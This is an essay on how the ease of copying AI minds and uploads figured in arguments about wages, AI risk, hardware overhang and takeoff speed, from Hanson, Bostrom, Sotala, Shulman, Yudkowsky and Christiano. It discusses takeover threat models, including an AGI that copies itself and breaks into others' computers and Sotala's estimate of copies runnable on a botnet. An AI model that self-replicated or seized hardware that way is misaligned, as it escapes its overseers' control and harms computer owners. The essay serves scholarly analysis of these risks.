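The model predicts wages, but many people have other income. When a critic on the mailing list read it as predicting poverty for everyone, Hanson (1998) replied in *Re: Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* that his results were consistent with either extreme, with people getting all the consumption or no more per head than the machines. On the main figures, the income of a household that lives on wages falls to one thirty-second of its starting level after ten years, while that of a household that owns a fixed fraction of all capital, including machines, grows about ninetyfold.

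In 1994 Hanson therefore advised people to spread their savings over shares and property, and suggested that new financial institutions might let them exchange part of their future wages for shares in a mutual fund. Hughes replied that most people would not trust such promises, and he preferred a guaranteed basic income. He had a point, since people with no savings have nothing to diversify, and even owners keep a constant share of growing capital only if they reinvest as much as other owners do. Hanson granted that politicians might have to compensate those who lost out, but observed that taxing uploads to support humans would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich, if wealth is measured per copy.

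Caplan objected to Hanson calling the owners "marginalized", because people who owned nearly everything would be fabulously wealthy and in charge. But he also thought their property was less safe than Hanson did. If fast uploads lived through thousands of years in one human year, he reckoned, even a 0.5 per cent chance per upload generation that they would seize human property would come to about 40 per cent a year. Hanson answered that societies rarely rob their retired members, because doing so would threaten the laws and banks on which everyone relies. He had made a similar point about revolt in 1994, when he remarked that short people do not rise up and kill the tall, and he thought it applied to AI systems as well. From the same comparison he argued that uploads should be allowed to live, work and trade among ordinary people, and should not be treated as property. The comparison is less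 reassuring if copies of one mind can coordinate better than short people can.

Caplan himself did not expect ems to revolt, because he thought employers would copy the most docile workaholics they could find. He thought this would make ems harmless and most of Hanson's comparisons with ordinary people wrong.

### Whether this future is bad

Hanson told Hughes that he had set out to forecast, not to recommend, and that he knew the scenario was scary. But he thinks better of it than most of his critics do. He believes it is good to create a being whose life is worth living, so he sees a moral objection, though not necessarily a decisive one, to a law that would raise wages by preventing vast numbers of uploads from existing. He also denies that low pay would make uploads miserable, since they need not suffer hunger, sickness or physical pain, and could live in surroundings that would look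 luxurious to people today.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson judged the em world by how many of its inhabitants find their lives worth living, and concluded that it does well. He also expected humans in it to get rich quickly but no longer be the centre of attention. Many readers found this world repellent. In remarks reprinted in *Superintelligence 18*, notes for an online reading group, Hanson compared these readers to parents tempted to disown a child, and asked them to look closely at how their descendants would live before deciding. If they still wanted to disown their descendants after that, he wrote, he could not confidently say they were wrong.

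## Copying as a premise in arguments about AI risk, 2001–2014

Hanson used copying to predict wages and economic growth, and he expected the result to be strange rather than catastrophic. In the following years, writers who feared a catastrophe began to cite copying as one reason to think AI would be unlike earlier technologies. They agreed that copying would be cheap but drew different conclusions. Some thought AI systems would be powerful because there would be so many of them. Others thought copies would cooperate better than people do, or would overwhelm institutions such as elections, which depend on nobody being able to create adult citizens quickly.

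### Bostrom's eight differences

Bostrom's 2003 essay on the ethics of advanced AI lists eight ways in which superintelligence would differ from other technologies. The fourth is that artificial minds are easy to copy. Because each extra copy would cost almost nothing beyond its hardware, Bostrom thought that artificial minds, including uploads, could soon exist "in great numbers".

This entry does not clearly distinguish stored copies from running ones, since Bostrom's only condition was that there must be hardware to store the minds. He added that it might be more efficient to concentrate the computing power in a single "super-intellect". Solomonoff had expressed a similar preference in 1985, favoring two experts in one head over two in the same room.

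The proviso matters because Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He excluded companies and the scientific community because their members are too loosely connected to count as one intellect. Nobody can have a conversation with the scientific community, for instance. A thousand copies of a good engineer would resemble a large engineering firm, so however much they produced, they would not be a superintelligence by this definition.

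In his 2003 essay, Bostrom used copying as a reason not to predict the course of AI from the history of other inventions, but he did not use it in his account of the danger. He thought that the first superintelligence might be unrivalled because of its skill at planning and the technologies it could develop, including weapons that could disarm a nuclear power. That single machine could then kill all other agents or stop them from interfering. His remedy, which was to give the machine a philanthropic top goal, also concerns the design of the first superintelligence.

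### Lists of advantages, 2012–2014

By 2012, lists of the advantages that AI would have over people regularly included copying. Muehlhauser and Salamon called it duplicability and expected the number of AIs to grow until they filled the available hardware. They also pointed out that a course improves only the person who takes it, whereas someone who owns many AIs can replace them all with copies of one that has become slightly better at its job. Solomonoff and Moravec had made this observation about the first round of training, and Muehlhauser and Salamon extended it to every later improvement.

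Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, gave copying a larger role, grouping it with perfect cooperation, better communication and the transfer of skills as "co-operative advantages". People often misunderstand one another because they attach different concepts to the same words, but copies would start with the same concepts. Minds that could separate a skill from their other knowledge could copy and share just that skill. Sotala compared the cost of a new digital mind, which is only the cost of access to hardware, with the $216,000 to $252,000 that American parents spent raising a child to eighteen.

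Sotala judged minds by their "optimization power", their general ability to achieve their goals. This depends on allies and resources as well as intelligence, so copies willing to help one another add to it directly. But he also saw that copying could be a disadvantage if uploads cooperated no better than people do. They would then bid down one another's wages, as Hanson had predicted, and be unable to use the wealth they collectively controlled.

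*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey by Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), made copying part of the case for concern. It gave two arguments that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could be catastrophic. In one, people gradually come to depend on AGIs for most work and most decisions, until people can no longer replace the AGIs. In the other, AGIs suddenly become "far more numerous or intelligent". Sotala and Yampolskiy wrote that even if AGIs were expensive to develop at first, people could copy them cheaply, so AGIs could spread quickly. This states the difference in cost between the first system and its copies more plainly than Good or Bostrom had, although it leaves out the cost of running each copy, which Sotala and Yampolskiy discussed separately under hardware overhang.

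The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, published an earlier version of the survey in July 2013 and recommended it both as a guide for researchers and as an introduction for newcomers. Newcomers would therefore have met copying early on, as an accepted premise.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) also lists duplicability among the advantages of digital minds. It defines a superintelligence as an intellect that does far better than people in almost every field that matters (quoted in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*), which is close to the 2003 definition. Bostrom distinguishes three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly cleverer. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform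 any existing system across very general fields.

Copying a machine of human ability leads most directly to the collective form of superintelligence, provided that there are enough copies and somebody organises them well. The same hardware might instead run one copy very fast, which would be the speed form. Neither produces a cleverer mind unless the copies work out how to design one. Under the collective form, a sufficiently large and capable society of copies could count as a superintelligence, which Bostrom had ruled out in 2003, although a thousand copied engineers would still fall short.

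The agreement among these lists is weaker evidence than it would be if their writers had worked independently. Muehlhauser led MIRI, Sotala was one of its research associates, and Salamon had worked there for years. They cited one another and drew on the same few essays by Hanson and Bostrom. Copying had become a standard premise within this small group. Any computer user knows that software is easy to copy, so nobody in the group had much reason to dispute the premise, but the inferences from it deserve more scrutiny.

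### Power through numbers

Sotala attempted a calculation of how many copies a digital mind could start by breaking into other people's computers. A botnet is a network of computers that an attacker has secretly taken over, and the largest estimate he cited was 350,000 machines. He took the power of a typical home computer from Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lend their computers to science. Its 290,000 active machines could together perform about 10^15 operations per second. He then assumed that future computers would be a hundred times as powerful and that a mind would need 10^13 operations per second. These assumptions give

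(350,000 / 290,000) × 10^15 × 100 / 10^13 ≈ 12,000 copies.

Sotala called this estimate relatively conservative, but it depends heavily on how much computing power one copy needs. The same paper cites an estimate of at least 10^18 operations per second for an upload, and at that rate the whole botnet could run only about an eighth of one. It also cites an estimate of 10^11 for a mind of a different design, which would allow 1.2 million copies. Botnet sizes were also uncertain. Another study Sotala mentioned found that botnets rarely exceeded a few thousand machines, enough for about a hundred copies on his assumptions.

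The calculation also treats the botnet as a single pool of computing power. On Sotala's figures, each copy would be spread across about 29 home computers connected by ordinary internet connections. A mind whose parts needed to communicate quickly might run very slowly or not at all. A program small enough to run on one computer would avoid this problem.

Even when the hardware is available, a thousand copies may not achieve a thousand times as much. Sotala cited a law that the computer architect Gene Amdahl had proposed in 1967 for programs that run on several processors. If a fraction f of the work can be divided among n processors, the work goes faster by a factor of

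1 / ((1 − f) + f/n).

He used it to discuss the processors inside one mind, but the same arithmetic applies to a team of copies. If 95 per cent of a research project can be divided among the copies and the rest has to be done in sequence, twenty copies would finish the project about ten times as fast as one, and a million copies just under twenty times as fast.

The million copies could still do a million separate projects, or one much larger project in the same time. Having many copies therefore helps most with broad work, such as running an economy, staffing an army or attacking many computer networks at once. It helps less in a race to make one discovery. Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence reflect this difference, because the collective form does best at problems that divide easily.

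Sotala and Yampolskiy observed that how suddenly society changed would also depend on how programmers improved the software. Although programmers could copy each improvement to millions of servers at once, a series of 1 per cent improvements would still change society gradually, while a single upgrade from the level of a chimpanzee to that of a person would change it suddenly.

In a 2012 paper on machine ethics, Muehlhauser and Helm gave two conditions for disaster, that an AI becomes too powerful for people to stop and that its goals differ from theirs. Copying contributes to the first condition, even without superhuman intelligence, if there are enough copies of a machine of human ability. The second condition needs a separate argument, such as the difficulty of specifying human values in a program, which Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss at length.

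Many copies of an obedient machine could also be dangerous if their owner was. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention that AGIs might give overwhelming military, economic or political power to whoever controls them, but set this aside to concentrate on harm that the owners did not intend. A dictator with a million loyal soldiers who can be replaced overnight is a threat even if every soldier does exactly what he is told, because the dictator's own goals are misaligned.

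Copying also changes how design mistakes are distributed. Suppose each of ten thousand independently designed machines has a 1 per cent chance of having dangerous goals. About a hundred will be dangerous, and the other 9,900 or so might help to contain them. If the ten thousand are instead copies of one design with the same 1 per cent chance, there is a 99 per cent chance that none is dangerous and a 1 per cent chance that all of them are. The expected number of dangerous machines is still a hundred, but if the copies are dangerous, there are no safe ones to help contain them. On the other hand, a developer who makes one safe machine can make as many as there is hardware to run.

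If a machine does have goals of its own, it may have a reason to copy itself. Sotala and Yampolskiy relied on earlier work by Stephen Omohundro and Bostrom, who argued that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and a better chance of survival. An AGI that reasoned this way might replicate itself and break into other computers, whatever its designers had asked it to do. This argument requires an AI that can make plans and carry them out, and the ease of copying software only makes one of those plans easier.

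### Would the copies act together?

A large population of copies would be more powerful if it acted as a unit. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that competition would favour uploads that acted this way. He used "superorganism" to mean a group of related uploads that are each ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims, as worker bees are for the hive.

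Shulman first argued that copying could make uploads more productive. People do their best work only when they are rested and interested. An upload's owner could save its state at such a moment, start a fresh copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply an upload's output several times for tasks that take less than an hour. The owner could also educate thousands or millions of copies in different ways, use the best as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. Uploads that cared about their own survival would try to escape this treatment, but members of a superorganism would accept it.

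Shulman proposed the same method for producing loyalty. The owner would put copies of one saved mind through psychological tests and staged temptations, and observe the software directly. If the mind proved trustworthy, every new copy would begin with the same motives. To address worries that experience might change the copies' values, the owner would replace each one with a fresh copy of the original state after a limited time. One round of testing can serve billions of copies, but any disloyalty that the tests miss will be present in all of them.

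Few people may want to live like this, but a few are enough, as in Hanson's example of the contract lawyer. Shulman cited a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third thought, or leaned towards thinking, that the person would survive. He acknowledged that the question concerns only a successor, not a second copy living at the same time. He also argued that a selfish upload would have a reason to make its descendants unselfish. If A cares equally about two future copies of herself, B and C, she will want B and C to care equally about each other.

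Competition would then help superorganisms spread. In a market where uploads earn only enough to pay for their hardware, a group with even a modest advantage in productivity could outbid the others for computers. Countries that banned superorganisms might fall behind countries that allowed them. Shulman imagined a war in which a surprise attack would destroy the enemy completely but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attackers. That prospect would appal an ordinary population, but a superorganism could regard the deaths as a temporary loss, because it would still have stored copies of the dead and could run them again as it built new hardware. It would need to expand its surviving hardware tenfold, so the example assumes that enough factories and power stations would survive.

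In January 2010 Shulman had extended the idea beyond uploads in a talk at Oxford, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*. Sotala later suggested that designers might build minds with no self-interest from the start. If they could, copies would share a goal without selection or frequent deletion. This assumes that designers can reliably choose an AI's goals, and people fear misaligned AI because they doubt this.

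Hanson was not persuaded, and replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He observed that both evolution and human organisations produce strong loyalty on a small scale and much less on a large one. For example, a firm's employees share more aims than a nation's citizens do. He doubted that a mind's values are a small, separate part that an engineer can hold constant while the rest adapts. Copies doing different jobs in different places would develop different habits and probably different values, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of resources.

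He also pointed out that replacing copies before they change limits what they can learn, because copies learn by adapting to their work. There may be no way to merge what a thousand specialists have learned into one mind. If the owner keeps returning to a single template, its copies may be adequate at every job but worse at each than a copy that had stayed in it. Shulman had allowed for saving new states after a copy had learned something useful. But such a copy has also had new experiences, so the owner would have to test its loyalty again. It is therefore hard to have copies that are very stable and also learn a great deal from their work.

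Hanson thought that uploads could achieve most of the same gains through property rights, contracts and trade. Before being copied, an upload might agree that the copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay its way. Copies of one mind would need property rights anyway, to protect them from copies of other minds. He accepted that workers copied from the same highly trained upload would coordinate a little better than strangers. He thought this might make organisations somewhat larger, but he saw no reason in it to expect one that covered the world.

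A reader's comment under Hanson's post raised the more basic difficulty that shared values help only if they are the right kind. A thousand copies of a selfish person all have the same values, but each wants things for itself. Suppose each copy can spend one unit of effort to produce ten units of benefit, shared equally among all thousand. A copy that makes the effort receives 0.01 units and loses 0.99 overall, so a selfish copy won't do it, even though each copy would gain nine units overall if they all did. A copy that cares about the total will make the effort, because the group gains nine units from it.

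This is the free-rider problem, which Sotala discussed as the main obstacle to cooperation in large human groups. Copying a mind does not remove it, but very similar copies might escape it if each knows that the others will reason exactly as it does, because each can then treat its own choice as a choice for all of them. This reasoning becomes less reliable as the copies' experiences diverge.

Shulman's argument is therefore strongest for copies selected or designed to serve a common goal that work briefly on similar tasks. It is weaker for copies that start from an ordinary human mind and then lead separate lives. Copying alone doesn't ensure cooperation in either case. A superorganism doesn't even require copies of the same person. In *Superorganism*, a wiki entry on Shulman's idea, Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala (2012) allow that its members might be scans of many different people.

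Shulman also did not think that a superorganism would necessarily be bad for humanity. A government staffed by copies of one mind might have enough copies to assign one to watch each resident. It could use the copies to enforce a permanent tyranny, or to defend a liberal constitution and prevent anyone from building weapons of mass destruction. Two hostile countries could enforce a treaty with joint teams of inspectors, each including copies loyal to each country. If the inspectors regularly returned to an earlier saved state, they would forget any secrets they had seen. Shulman concluded that superorganisms would make it easier to form a singleton, Bostrom's term for a single decision-making authority at the highest level. This would increase the danger of a world government with bad values and reduce the danger of endless competition that gradually destroyed everything people care about.

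### Votes, welfare and the claims of copies

The political difficulties of copying would arise even if every copy were honest, peaceful and no cleverer than anyone else. But they depend on copies mattering morally or having legal rights. A program that feels and wants nothing may have no claim to a vote, however many copies of it are running.

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, examined two widely accepted rules. One is that people may decide for themselves how many children to have. The other, at least in richer countries, is that society must provide for children whose parents cannot or will not. They imagined an upload who wants as large a clan of copies as possible. Every copy is adult from the start and shares the wish to multiply, so the clan soon cannot pay for its electricity and computers. If society pays instead,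 the clan keeps growing until the money runs out.

If the clan of uploads doubled every day and society could afford to support a billion uploads, a single founder's clan would exhaust the budget in thirty days. Doubling the budget would postpone the crisis by one day. In practice the clan could grow only as fast as it could obtain computers, but the welfare system would be paying for those. Bostrom and Yudkowsky concluded that society would have to change at least one of the rules, but they did not think this refuted the moral principles behind the rules. The rules suit beings who need nine months of gestation and fifteen to twenty years of growth, and who inherit none of their parents' skills.

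Storing copies might be a compromise, though the chapter does not consider it. A society that could not afford to run every member of the clan could save some and run them again later. People could dispute whether that would be more like sleep or death, especially if nobody could say when the money would be available. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter suggested in 2012 that cheap copying might make individual lives less valuable. That seems plausible when a recent backup exists and only a day's memories would be lost, but it does not follow that a person matters less because there are more people like her.

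Later, in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) asked what would happen to ordinary political principles if digital minds had the same moral status as people. They were interested in beings that could get far more well-being than a person from the same resources. Easy reproduction was one of nine ways this could happen. Others included a lower cost of living, faster thought and more intense pleasure. Only easy reproduction is about copying, but these factors reinforce one another, because minds that cost less to support can also be more numerous.

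If digital minds can be copied, a universal basic income could become too small for people to live on. For illustration, Shulman and Bostrom supposed that the energy that supports one person for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, so a digital mind would cost 1/120 as much to support as a person. In a country of ten million people, a $100 billion fund could pay each person $10,000 a year, just enough to live on. If 90 million digital minds joined them and everyone got an equal share, each share would fall to $1,000. People could not live on that, though a digital mind would need only about $83. If the government tried to save as many lives as possible, it would spend the entire fund on 1.2 billion digital minds and give the people nothing.

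Voting raises the same problem more acutely. If each copy has a vote, digital minds could become a large majority and control taxes, welfare and property law. How soon this could happen depends on the price of the hardware each copy needs. At $50,000 each, ten million extra voters would cost $500 billion, which only a government or a very large company could pay. At $500 each, they would cost $5 billion, which some individuals could afford. A candidate might only need to rent the hardware. A $50,000 machine that lasts five years costs about $27 a day, so somebody who could rent ten million of them could start ten million stored supporters on polling day for about $270 million. Electoral law would presumably prevent this by requiring voters to have existed for more than a day.

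Shulman and Bostrom suggested that anyone who makes copies of themselves might have to share their vote with the copies. A thousand copies would each have a thousandth of a vote, so nobody could win an election by copying themselves. They argued that this need not discriminate against digital minds, because people would adopt similar rules for themselves if they could duplicate adults or produce a baby every few minutes. For example, parents might have to pay a deposit or obtain a permit for each child.

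Whether a shared vote is just depends on whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running twice, a question they mentioned only in a note. On the day of copying, one vote for both seems reasonable. After thirty years, the two may have different friends, jobs and opinions, and it is harder to explain why each should get half a vote when human twins get one each.

Shulman and Bostrom hoped for a compromise in which people did well without having an equal share. They compared giving all resources to people, giving all of them to digital minds, and giving 99.99 per cent to digital minds and 0.01 per cent to people. For someone who wanted to maximise total well-being, the split would be almost as good as giving digital minds everything. It might also be good for people, if digital minds made the world rich enough. Total wealth would have to grow ten-thousandfold before 0.01 per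 cent of it equalled everything that people have now. At the 18-month doubling time in Hanson's growth model, that would take about twenty years.

The compromise would also have to last when people were a tiny minority. Shulman and Bostrom proposed creating a majority of contented digital minds that wanted to preserve it and would design their successors to want the same. This majority resembles the loyal population in Shulman's 2010 paper, with the protection of humanity as its common aim. The proposal would face the problem that Hanson had raised, since the arrangement would have to survive as the copies learned and changed. It also raises the question of whether people may decide in advance what another mind will want. Parents teach their children to respect existing institutions, but many people would object if parents used genetic engineering to guarantee that respect.

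## How soon many copies would follow the first: the dispute of 1993–2018

Copied voters and workers would need computers to run on. From the 1990s onwards, writers on AI disagreed about whether those computers would already exist when somebody finished the first capable program, or whether factories would have to build them afterwards.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave a reason to expect spare computers. He predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He based these dates largely on the steady improvement of hardware, but thought the software would probably be tricky to write and involve many false starts. He therefore expected self-aware machines to arrive only after computers had become substantially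 more powerful than the brain.

Vinge's remark about software implies that computers would have spare capacity when the program arrived. If computing power doubles every two years and the program comes ten years after a computer first matches the brain, a computer of the same price could by then run 32 copies. Vinge did not make this calculation. He argued, as Good had, that a runaway would happen because the new minds would be cleverer than people and would create others cleverer still. Reading his remark as a forecast of many copies is therefore an interpretation.

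It was also uncertain whether software would come last. Vinge described a 1992 workshop where some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Others suspected that single neurons do far more than most people assumed, so the gap might be a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubled every two years, closing the smaller gap would take 20 years and closing the larger one would take 66.

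### Hardware overhang

In October 2010 Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, argued at a conference in Munich that the abruptness of the change would depend on whether the hardware or the software for human-level AI arrived first. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010) started from a forecast they found in Moravec, Solomonoff and Vinge. The forecast was that cheap hardware would exceed the brain's processing power within several decades and the software would follow within another two decades, so human-level AI would probably exist before 2060.

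The second step is doubtful. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary he posted the day after the talk, Sandberg noted that hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 and that the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, but that machine intelligence had not improved as radically. He suspected that progress depended on rare insights and on experiments that must be done in sequence, so ten thousand people working for one year probably could not match a thousand working for ten years.

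If software is that hard to develop, hardware will keep improving before the software is ready, creating a hardware overhang. AI Impacts (2018), in *Hardware overhang*, describes the alternative, in which the first powerful AI is very expensive and therefore stays rare.

Suppose that the largest computer any project can afford costs $1 billion. In year 0 it can run exactly one copy of a program as capable as a person, and a dollar buys twice as much computing every two years. After t years, a machine of the same price can run

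N(t) = 2^(t/2)

copies. If hardware is the last obstacle, the program is ready and waiting in year 0. If software is the last obstacle, suppose that programmers finish it in year 20.

| Year | Copies on one machine if hardware comes last | Copies on one machine if software comes last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 32 | 0 |
| 18 | 512 | 0 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 22 | 2,048 | 2,048 |

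From year 20 the columns are identical, but in the late case the first thousand copies appear at once instead of over twenty years. People therefore can't learn by watching what one copy does, then two, then four, as they could in the early case. Sandberg thought that most societies would then be unprepared, that there would be little time to make the AIs docile, and that developers would be tempted to compromise on safety to be first.

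The owner could instead use the spare hardware for speed, as Salamon (2011) pointed out. With the invented figures, one copy might run 1,024 times as fast as a person, if its program could use the whole machine efficiently. Each day it would then do as much thinking as a person does in nearly three years.

Sandberg concluded that optimists about software should expect an early change that at first goes no faster than hardware improves, while pessimists should expect a late and very sharp one. He doubted that anyone could coherently argue for a late but smooth change.

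However, his explanation for the delay also implies that the explosion expected to follow would be weaker, because artificial researchers would face the same bottlenecks as human ones. Running them faster would speed up thinking that has to happen in sequence, but it would not speed up slow experiments.

The argument also assumes that a mind needs a fixed amount of hardware. The economist James Miller had pointed out two years earlier that better hardware can make up for worse software. His post appears in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a collection of blog posts mostly from late 2008. Miller imagined a group that would spend $300 million to run a brain emulation as soon as that sum was enough to do it. By renting computers at off-peak times, the group could use roughly $3 billion worth of hardware for a thousand hours. The emulation might run at a tenth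 of human speed, so the group would get a hundred hours of human thought at $3 million an hour.

At this hypothetical rate of improvement, the price would take 33 years to fall to $30 an hour, or 13 years if programmers also made the software a thousand times as efficient. If someone gets a poor program working on an enormous computer before anyone writes a good one, the first copy will use all the available hardware, even though software was the hard part. Hardware for more copies will become available later, as programmers improve the program.

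*Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that an AI needing a significant fraction of the world's computing power might itself find algorithms and chip designs that soon made it possible to run a thousand much faster AIs. It also mentions reusing training computers to run copies.

### Could one project outgrow the world?

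If many copies appeared quickly, they might all belong to one owner. In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether a single project could get so far ahead that it took over the world. Hanson explained his view using the case he understood best, uploads, which he called "bots".

Hanson expected dozens of groups to try to emulate a brain once an attempt with a 1 per cent chance of success cost less than $1 billion. He doubted that the winner would be much more than a year ahead, since there were probably few ways to do it and news of a success would attract enormous investment. The first bots might be too expensive to use, but once they cost substantially less than the wages of a profession, some project would find the income irresistible and start selling them, even at the risk of leaks. The leader might make trillions of dollars, and its country might dominate the world as much as Britain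 once had, but he saw no way for it to take over.

Hanson's historical argument also concerned copying, but of ideas rather than programs. He said that humans gained a vast lead over other animals because the animals could not copy what humans had learned, while farmers and industrialists gained far smaller leads because their neighbours could copy them. He also cited Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart had planned to use computer tools to build better ones, but he lost most of his funding a few years later. Hanson thought that useful tools require thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community.

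Yudkowsky found it flabbergasting to compare Engelbart's tools with a self-improving AI, because the tools could not redesign their users' brains. He thought copying mattered much less than this kind of redesign. To him, uploads were just people in silicon, and Hanson's scenario was more of the same at a higher speed.

The case for copying came mainly from Shulman, who wrote a guest post called *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*. He considered the moment when a project can run an emulated engineer for less than it costs to hire a human one. From then on, the project's research is limited by its computers and no longer by the supply of experts. Shulman described this with three quantities:

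- s is the project's knowledge, measured in the researcher-years it has spent on improving emulations.
- h is the amount of hardware it has.
- e is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, which rises as s rises.

Knowledge then grows at the rate

ds/dt = h × e(s).

If e is proportional to s, knowledge doubles at regular intervals, and ten times as much hardware makes each interval a tenth as long. If e rises more slowly than s, each doubling takes longer than the last, and if e rises faster, each takes less time.

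If 5,000 people had worked for ten years to reach this point, their effort would total 50,000 researcher-years. A thousand copies working at human speed would need fifty years to match that, while a million would need eighteen days. Shulman expected a government to provide hardware for many millions of copies by handing over much of the country's server capacity. The first step of this argument reappears in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which also predicts that automated researchers will outnumber leading human ones by orders of magnitude soon after they become possible.

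Shulman's scenario could happen even if no computers were idle. In the invented example, a copy needs about $1 million of hardware in year 20. If the world has a thousand of the $1 billion machines, they could run about a million copies, provided somebody can divert them from their existing work. The number of copies could therefore jump even if hardware had always been the limit, because many computers would become worth diverting at about the same time.

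Hanson replied that Shulman had misunderstood the economics. If an emulated engineer costs $10 an hour to run and would earn $100 an hour working for somebody else, using it for the project's own research really costs $100 an hour, because the project gives up that income. Rivals with money can invest in research too, and Miller added that a rival with good prospects could borrow whatever it needed.

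Hanson was right about the cost of not renting the engineers out, but a project that values its lead more than the money can still refuse, and its rivals will then have to pay for human engineers. Shulman thought the project would also have a commercial reason to refuse, because selling the technology would probably mean losing control of it, and competitors would then drive down the price. He also expected any government that understood what was happening to take the project over.

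The ease of copying an AI supports both sides of this dispute. It gives the leading project a workforce, but a rival that stole one file could have the same workforce. In an earlier exchange, Yudkowsky had noted that many people can use a good design at once unless patents prevent it, whereas an AI that seized the poorly defended computers on the internet might keep other AIs off them. One project could therefore stay ahead by keeping its program secret or by holding most of the hardware. Shulman thought secrecy was feasible. He recalled that the Manhattan Project had kept its work secret from Nazi Germany more successfully than from the Soviet Union, because many of its scientists supported communism.

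*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) later reduced the dispute to k, the return on thinking that an AI reinvests in improving itself. The term is borrowed from nuclear reactors, where k is the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron. If k is well below 1, even "millions of von Neumanns" achieve only logarithmically more than one would, and copies may not be worth their cost. If k is slightly above 1, the first expensive AIs do a small part of the world's work, and their share grows as they get cheaper. Yudkowsky attributed this view roughly to Hanson, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it.

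In the case Yudkowsky defended, k is well above 1. The AI rewrites its own software, or buys or steals access to vastly more hardware, without waiting for anyone to build new chip factories. It can only get hardware this way if many suitable computers already exist. Yudkowsky's rapid takeoff can therefore depend on existing hardware as much as Shulman's does, although he imagined the AI using it to become smarter rather than to run more copies.

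### A slightly worse system first

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether there would be a "first" system in any useful sense. He argued that people can usually work out how to make a slightly worse version of something before they can make the thing itself. Somebody would therefore build a slightly worse AI before the one everyone is waiting for, and the worse one would already be transforming the economy and military power when the better one arrived.

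In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano expected a slow takeoff, which he defined as the world economy doubling over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. This would be slow only compared with a fast takeoff. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, while an economy that grows at 3 per cent a year takes about 23 years to double.

His objection changes what happens to the overhang. In the invented example, software came last and the number of copies on one machine went from zero to 1,024 in year 20. Suppose instead that the machine is already running 1,024 copies of a program nine tenths as productive. Replacing them with the better program raises output by about 11 per cent. The computers are as powerful as in the first case, but none has been standing idle. Sandberg found this kind of late, smooth change hard to defend.

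Yudkowsky responded to the essay passage by passage in 2021, in Yudkowsky and Christiano's *Comments on "Takeoff Speeds"*. But the strongest answer to it may be an idea he put forward in 2008, before the essay was written, that an AI's self-improvement would be flat below some threshold and explosive above it. His 2013 paper gives a physical example of such a threshold. The first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942, had a neutron multiplication factor (k) of 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled every two minutes until the physicists shut it down. At slightly lower values of k, the neutron level had risen a little and then settled, so a small change in k made a large difference to the outcome.

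Something similar could happen with copies if people have to supervise them. Suppose there are a thousand researchers and each copy takes up a tenth of one researcher's time. The researchers can supervise only 10,000 copies, even if there is enough hardware for a million. The overhang would persist despite the program's wide use, and a slightly better program that needs no supervision could fill the unused hardware at once.

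Whether this refutes Christiano depends on how gradually the need for supervision disappears. If programmers reduce it from a tenth of a researcher's time to a hundredth and then to a thousandth, the number of copies goes from 10,000 to 100,000 to a million, and people see each stage. The threshold makes the change abrupt only if a single improvement removes most of the need for supervision. Yudkowsky thought self-improvement worked like this, but the analogy with neutrons cannot show that it does, and he said he did not intend it as an argument.

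A slightly worse system might also exist but not be widely used. Hanson had expected regulators and customers to take months or years to accept bots, and Shulman had given reasons for a leading project to keep its technology to itself. People outside the project would then see a sudden change even if its engineers had made steady progress.

### What each side would have expected to see

These writers were mostly arguing about machines that did not exist, but their positions imply different observations.

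| Position | Before a system matches people | Once one does |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Sandberg, if software comes last | Computers far more powerful than a brain, with disappointing programs | Very many copies, or very fast ones, almost at once |
| Shulman and Sandberg, if hardware comes last | Good programs waiting for bigger computers | A few copies on the largest machines, then growth at the pace of hardware |
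| Hanson, for uploads | Many projects, with frequent leaks and leads of about a year at most | Several sellers, and faster growth across the whole economy |
| Shulman in 2008, for uploads | Progress by thousands of human engineers | Millions of copies working on one project's own research, and a growing lead |
| Yudkowsky | Systems that improve themselves a little and then stall | One system that soon outgrows the rest of the world |
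| Christiano | Slightly worse systems in wide use and already speeding up the economy | Better copies replacing the earlier ones |

Vinge would have expected the powerful computers in the first row. But he also predicted that automation would take over increasingly high-level jobs as the singularity approached, which fits Christiano's view just as well.

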